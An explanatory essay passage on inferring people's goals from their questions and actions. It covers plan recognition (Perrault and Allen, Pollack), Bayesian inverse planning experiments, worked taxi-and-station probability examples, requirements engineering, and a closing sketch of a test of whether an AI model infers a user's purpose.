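⇒ B(*S*, W(*A*, *S* tells *A* *t*))
⇒ B(*S*, W(*A*, *A* knows *t*))

He answers, "Yes, at 3:15." The "yes" meets the goal in the first line and the time meets the goal in the last.

None of these steps is logically valid. Someone who asks whether it is going to rain may be hoping that it won't, and Perrault and Allen have a rule for that case too. Their program therefore rates each possible plan. When incompatible guesses start from the same point, the program divides that point's rating among them. It lowers the rating of a plan that includes something the agent can't do, or an action whose effects already hold.

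The last of these heuristics often takes the hearer beyond the literal question. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" at dinner usually knows the answer already, so she must have a further goal. This reasoning resembles the guarantee test, because a result she is already sure of can't be her reason for speaking.

The program could apply its rules indefinitely to infer higher goals, from knowing the time to boarding the train to attending a wedding, but it stops when its guesses reach one of the goals it was given to expect. Its designers made boarding the top goal because they decided that a clerk needs to know nothing higher. This works well for giving out gate numbers, but if the train is full, a clerk who knows only about boarding can offer just the next train, and not a coach that could get the traveller to the wedding.

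"Do you know when the train leaves?" can be a request for the departure time, but a parent leaving a child at the station may ask it and want only a "yes". Allen and Perrault distinguish a hearer who infers a further goal in order to be helpful from one who infers it because the speaker meant him to. If the hearer can't give the time, he can simply answer the question in the first case, but he owes the speaker an explanation in the second.

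Israel and Sidner (1981) note in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that people may also just state their goals, without asking a question, and expect a response that meets them. If the traveller tells a hotel porter "My goal is to get a taxi", she is probably asking for help. He could hail one, or tell her that the hotel's minibus is about to leave for the station. Mentioning the minibus is better only if he is right about why she wants the taxi.

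### When the plan rests on a mistake

Suppose the traveller asks the porter when the number 16 bus leaves. She thinks it goes to the station, but he knows that it goes to the harbour. If he assumes that she knows this too, he will conclude that she wants to go to the harbour. He will answer her question correctly, and she will catch the wrong bus.

In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, Pollack argues that earlier models of conversation were open to this kind of failure because they assumed that the person with the plan and the person inferring it have the same beliefs about actions. She instead treats a plan as a mental state of the agent. An observer's judgement that the plan is invalid then corresponds to a particular discrepancy between the agent's beliefs and the observer's.

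The porter can then ask himself what she would have to believe for her question to make sense. If she believes the 16 goes to the station, he should tell her that it doesn't and that she needs the 12. If the 16 does go there but isn't running today, their beliefs differ about whether it is running, and he should tell her that it isn't. In a longer study, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, Pollack makes the same argument about programs that answer questions. Such programs may infer the wrong plan, and even when they recognise a faulty one, they have no principled way to choose a helpful reply.

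Allowing for mistaken beliefs makes the goal harder to identify, because more goals fit each question. The traveller might know where the 16 goes and want to see the boats. The porter has to judge which explanation is more likely, but the rules for the station clerk give only rough ratings.

### Watching an agent move

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express such judgements as probabilities. Their observer assumes that an agent usually takes an efficient route to its goal, with occasional lapses, and applies Bayes' rule:

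P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had that goal. The second is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything.

They compared this method with people's judgements of simple animations. A small circle, which they described as an intelligent alien, moved across a grid towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 people watched the circle until it paused, then rated how likely each goal was.

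The gap in the wall clearly affected which goal people thought the circle had. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. When the wall was solid, going round the top was the efficient way to both. When there was a gap, the efficient way to B was through it, so people who saw the circle go round thought B less likely. Several steps later, when the circle's latest movements fitted both goals equally well, they still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they were taking into account that it hadn't used the gap.

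Baker and colleagues tested four models of the observer:

- **Fixed goal:** the agent has one goal throughout, and any detour is a lapse.
- **Changing goals:** after each step, there is some chance that the agent switches to another goal.
- **Subgoals:** the agent has one final goal but may go somewhere else on the way.
- **Latest movement:** the agent is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards.

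In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had "in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys to a single visible goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

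| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new journey | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied along it. In the third, the fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, so it couldn't learn from the detours. The changing-goals model treated every detour as a change of mind and expected more of them at random. (The figures for that model and the latest-movement rule in the third experiment come from versions that Baker and colleagues extended to make predictions.)

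These results are strong evidence that people reason about efficient routes, at least in small mazes where they know that the circle has a goal. But the model also assumes that the agent knows the whole maze. An alien that went round the wall because it hadn't noticed the gap would seem to be heading for A, which is the kind of error that worried Pollack. Baker and colleagues say that their method could be extended to infer beliefs as well as goals, though this would take much more computation.

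People also organise more ordinary actions by purpose. *Stories Are to Entertain* (Brewer and Lichtenstein, 1982) describes experiments in which people watched videotapes of an actor doing things like setting up a slide projector. They largely agreed on which actions served which others, and they remembered actions higher in this hierarchy better than lower ones. If an action appeared out of its usual order, they tended to recall it in its usual place. But agreement is easier when everyone knows what a projector is for, and a viewer could remember every step without knowing why the actor wanted to show slides.

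### A change of mind or a stop on the way?

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly turns, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, in which case she seems to have exchanged one goal for another. Or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be continuing with the plan she already had by going to the next place on her list.

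One walk may not be enough to decide between these explanations, but a second could help. If she planned to stop at the letterbox, she should pass it again even if she starts from another street. If she just changed her mind, there is no particular reason to expect her there. The third experiment used the same sort of evidence. People were more confident that the alien had an intermediate stop when its detour was longer and when it went through the same place from several starting points. They didn't infer a stop when a wall explained the detour.

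People don't treat every change of direction as part of a larger plan. In the first two experiments, a model in which goals can change matched their judgements best. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the displays the highest probability, which suggests that people adapted their explanations to what they saw.

An observer can always defend the claim that agents never truly substitute one goal for another by adding more structure to the agent's plan, just as someone can explain any path, however erratic, by adding enough stops. Baker and colleagues point out that such explanations risk overfitting, or treating accidents as intended. Their method counters this by giving more complex goals a lower prior probability. An observer should therefore accept a higher goal that explains one change of direction only if it also predicts something else.

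Still, the experiments can't refute the claim. The experimenters drew the paths, so the aliens had no goals to change, and the results only show how people interpret what they see. The models also can't represent *why* the agent wants to reach a place. If A and B were both wells and the alien wanted water, going to B instead of A would change only its plan, but the model would count this as a new goal. The subgoal model has the opposite problem, since it counts posting a letter on the way home as a subgoal even though posting it isn't a step toward getting home.

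A better test would give the alien a reason to visit the places. Suppose people saw it carry a bucket to well A, find the well dry, and turn towards well B. If they predicted that it would ignore both wells once rain filled the bucket, they would be attributing a higher goal to it. If they expected it to go to B anyway, they would be treating B as its new final goal.

### What a blocked route reveals

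*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) uses an inferred goal to predict what an agent would do if its surroundings changed. Someone watching an agent often can't tell an end from a means without such a change.

Suppose a stranger with a suitcase is standing at a taxi rank. An observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the stranger wants the ride for its own sake, like the visitor who longed to ride in a black cab, and a 0.8 chance that the ride is only a means of reaching the station. The next table gives the chance of several observations under each explanation. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to each observation separately, starting from 0.2.

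| What the observer sees | Chance if the ride is the end | Chance if it is a means | Probability that the ride is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis are running, and he takes one to the station | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| There are no taxis, and he takes a bus to the station | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| There are no taxis, and he waits for one | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| He is already at the station, and he hails a taxi | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

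For example, if he waits, the calculation is

P(end | waits) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

In the first row, both explanations predict the taxi ride equally well, so seeing it leaves the probability at 0.2. Watching the stranger take a hundred taxis to the station would also leave it at 0.2, provided that nothing ever got in the way. Alice's choice of vegetables over ice cream was uninformative for the same reason.

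The blocked route is informative only about the explanations that the observer has considered. Suppose he now remembers that some people want a taxi both to get to the station and to make a private telephone call on the way. He gives this explanation a probability of 0.1 and reduces the simple wish to reach the station to 0.7. Someone who needs privacy is also unlikely to take the bus, so let the chance that he waits be 0.7. If the stranger waits, the probabilities are now:

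- the ride is the end: 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.50
- he wants only to reach the station: 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25
- he also wants to make a private call: 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25

The probability that the ride is an end in itself has fallen from 0.64 to 0.50, although the stranger did the same thing. Seeing the stranger wait longer won't distinguish the first explanation from the third, because waiting is equally likely under both.

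A different change of circumstances could. Suppose the taxi firm offers him a quiet office with a telephone. He can now make his call in private, so if that was why he refused the bus, the chance that he keeps waiting falls to 0.1, the same as for someone who wants only to reach the station. If the ride is the end, it stays at 0.7. If he keeps waiting, the probability that the ride is the end rises to

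(0.50 × 0.7) / (0.50 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

It doesn't reach 1, and another purpose that the observer hasn't thought of could bring it down again.

### Asking why and how

Asking about someone's goal is often easier than waiting for an event, such as a strike, to reveal it. The clerk in Perrault and colleagues' model asks when a passenger's question fits both of the goals he expects. A passenger who asks "When is the Windsor train?" may want to travel to Windsor or to meet someone arriving from there. The clerk forms the goal of finding out which, and asks "The train to Windsor?" Once she says yes, he can tell her that it leaves at 3:15.

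In goal-oriented requirements engineering, software engineers work out what a program should do by first finding out what people want to achieve with it. They ask "why?" about a requirement to find the goal it serves, and "how?" about a goal to find the steps that would achieve it.

Suppose a taxi firm tells an engineer that its new program must text passengers when their taxi is two minutes away. She asks why, and the manager says passengers need to be on the kerb when the taxi arrives. She asks why that matters, and he says drivers lose time waiting. Texting passengers was therefore a plan for saving drivers' time, and a live map on the passenger's phone might work better.

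She then goes back down by asking how passengers will come to be on the kerb in time. They need to know when the taxi will arrive and which side of the street it will stop on. The firm hadn't asked for the side of the street to be included, and passengers wouldn't learn it from the text or the map unless someone added it. Asking "How?" can reveal a missing subgoal, just as the clerk's reasoning revealed that the passenger needed a gate.

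The engineer also has to decide when to stop asking why. The manager may truthfully say that saving drivers' time makes the firm more money, but this doesn't help much with designing the program, since the firm could also make money by selling its cars and opening a café. The useful goal is high enough to allow an alternative to the text message but low enough that the program can still help achieve it.

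She should also ask whether there is any other reason for the requirement. If the city's taxi licence requires a text message, the map can't replace it, even if the map gets passengers to the kerb sooner.

### Replacing what someone wants for its own sake

An observer who looks for a higher goal behind every request can make the opposite mistake. Allen and Perrault describe a customer who asks a shop assistant "Where are the steaks?" and gets the reply "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that she wants steaks and decided to fetch them himself. They count this as helpful behaviour, and it may occur even if he knows she intended to get the steaks herself.

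This is often helpful, but if she enjoys choosing her own meat, he has achieved the goal he inferred and taken away part of what she wanted. The child on the third step who refused help jumping down would have had the same complaint. Similarly, a porter spoils the visitor's day by putting him on the hotel's minibus, even though it gets him to the station quickly and free of charge.

Which mistake is worse depends on the case, so the most probable goal isn't always the best one to act on. Suppose no taxis are running and a program on the stranger's phone can book a bus, keep waiting for a taxi, or ask him what he wants. Let *p* be the probability that the ride is his end. Sending him by bus costs him 10 if he wanted the ride and nothing otherwise. Making him wait costs 6 if he only wanted to reach the station and nothing otherwise. A question costs 1 in either case, for the interruption. The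 expected costs are:

- book the bus: 10*p*
- keep waiting: 6(1 − *p*)
- ask: 1

When *p* is 0.2, these come to 2, 4.8 and 1, so the program should ask, even though the ride is probably only a means. It should book the bus without asking if *p* is below 0.1, and wait without asking if *p* is above about 0.83. If the figure for asking were 3 because he was on an important call, booking the bus would be the best choice when *p* is 0.2.

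When someone types "get me a taxi", an assistant built on a language model has to decide whether the taxi ride is the user's goal or a plan for reaching another goal. A test of whether the assistant recovers the purpose behind a request should therefore include both kinds of user. In one conversation, the user might mention a train to catch, and in another, the user might write that he has wanted to ride in a black cab since he was a boy. Both would then ask for a taxi, and the assistant would be told that none was available.

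A good assistant would look up the bus for the first user and, for the second, find out when taxis would be running again. If the test included only people with trains to catch, an assistant that always looked for the quickest way to the station would get a perfect score without inferring anything. A third group, whose earlier messages gave no clue, would show whether the assistant asked when it needed to.
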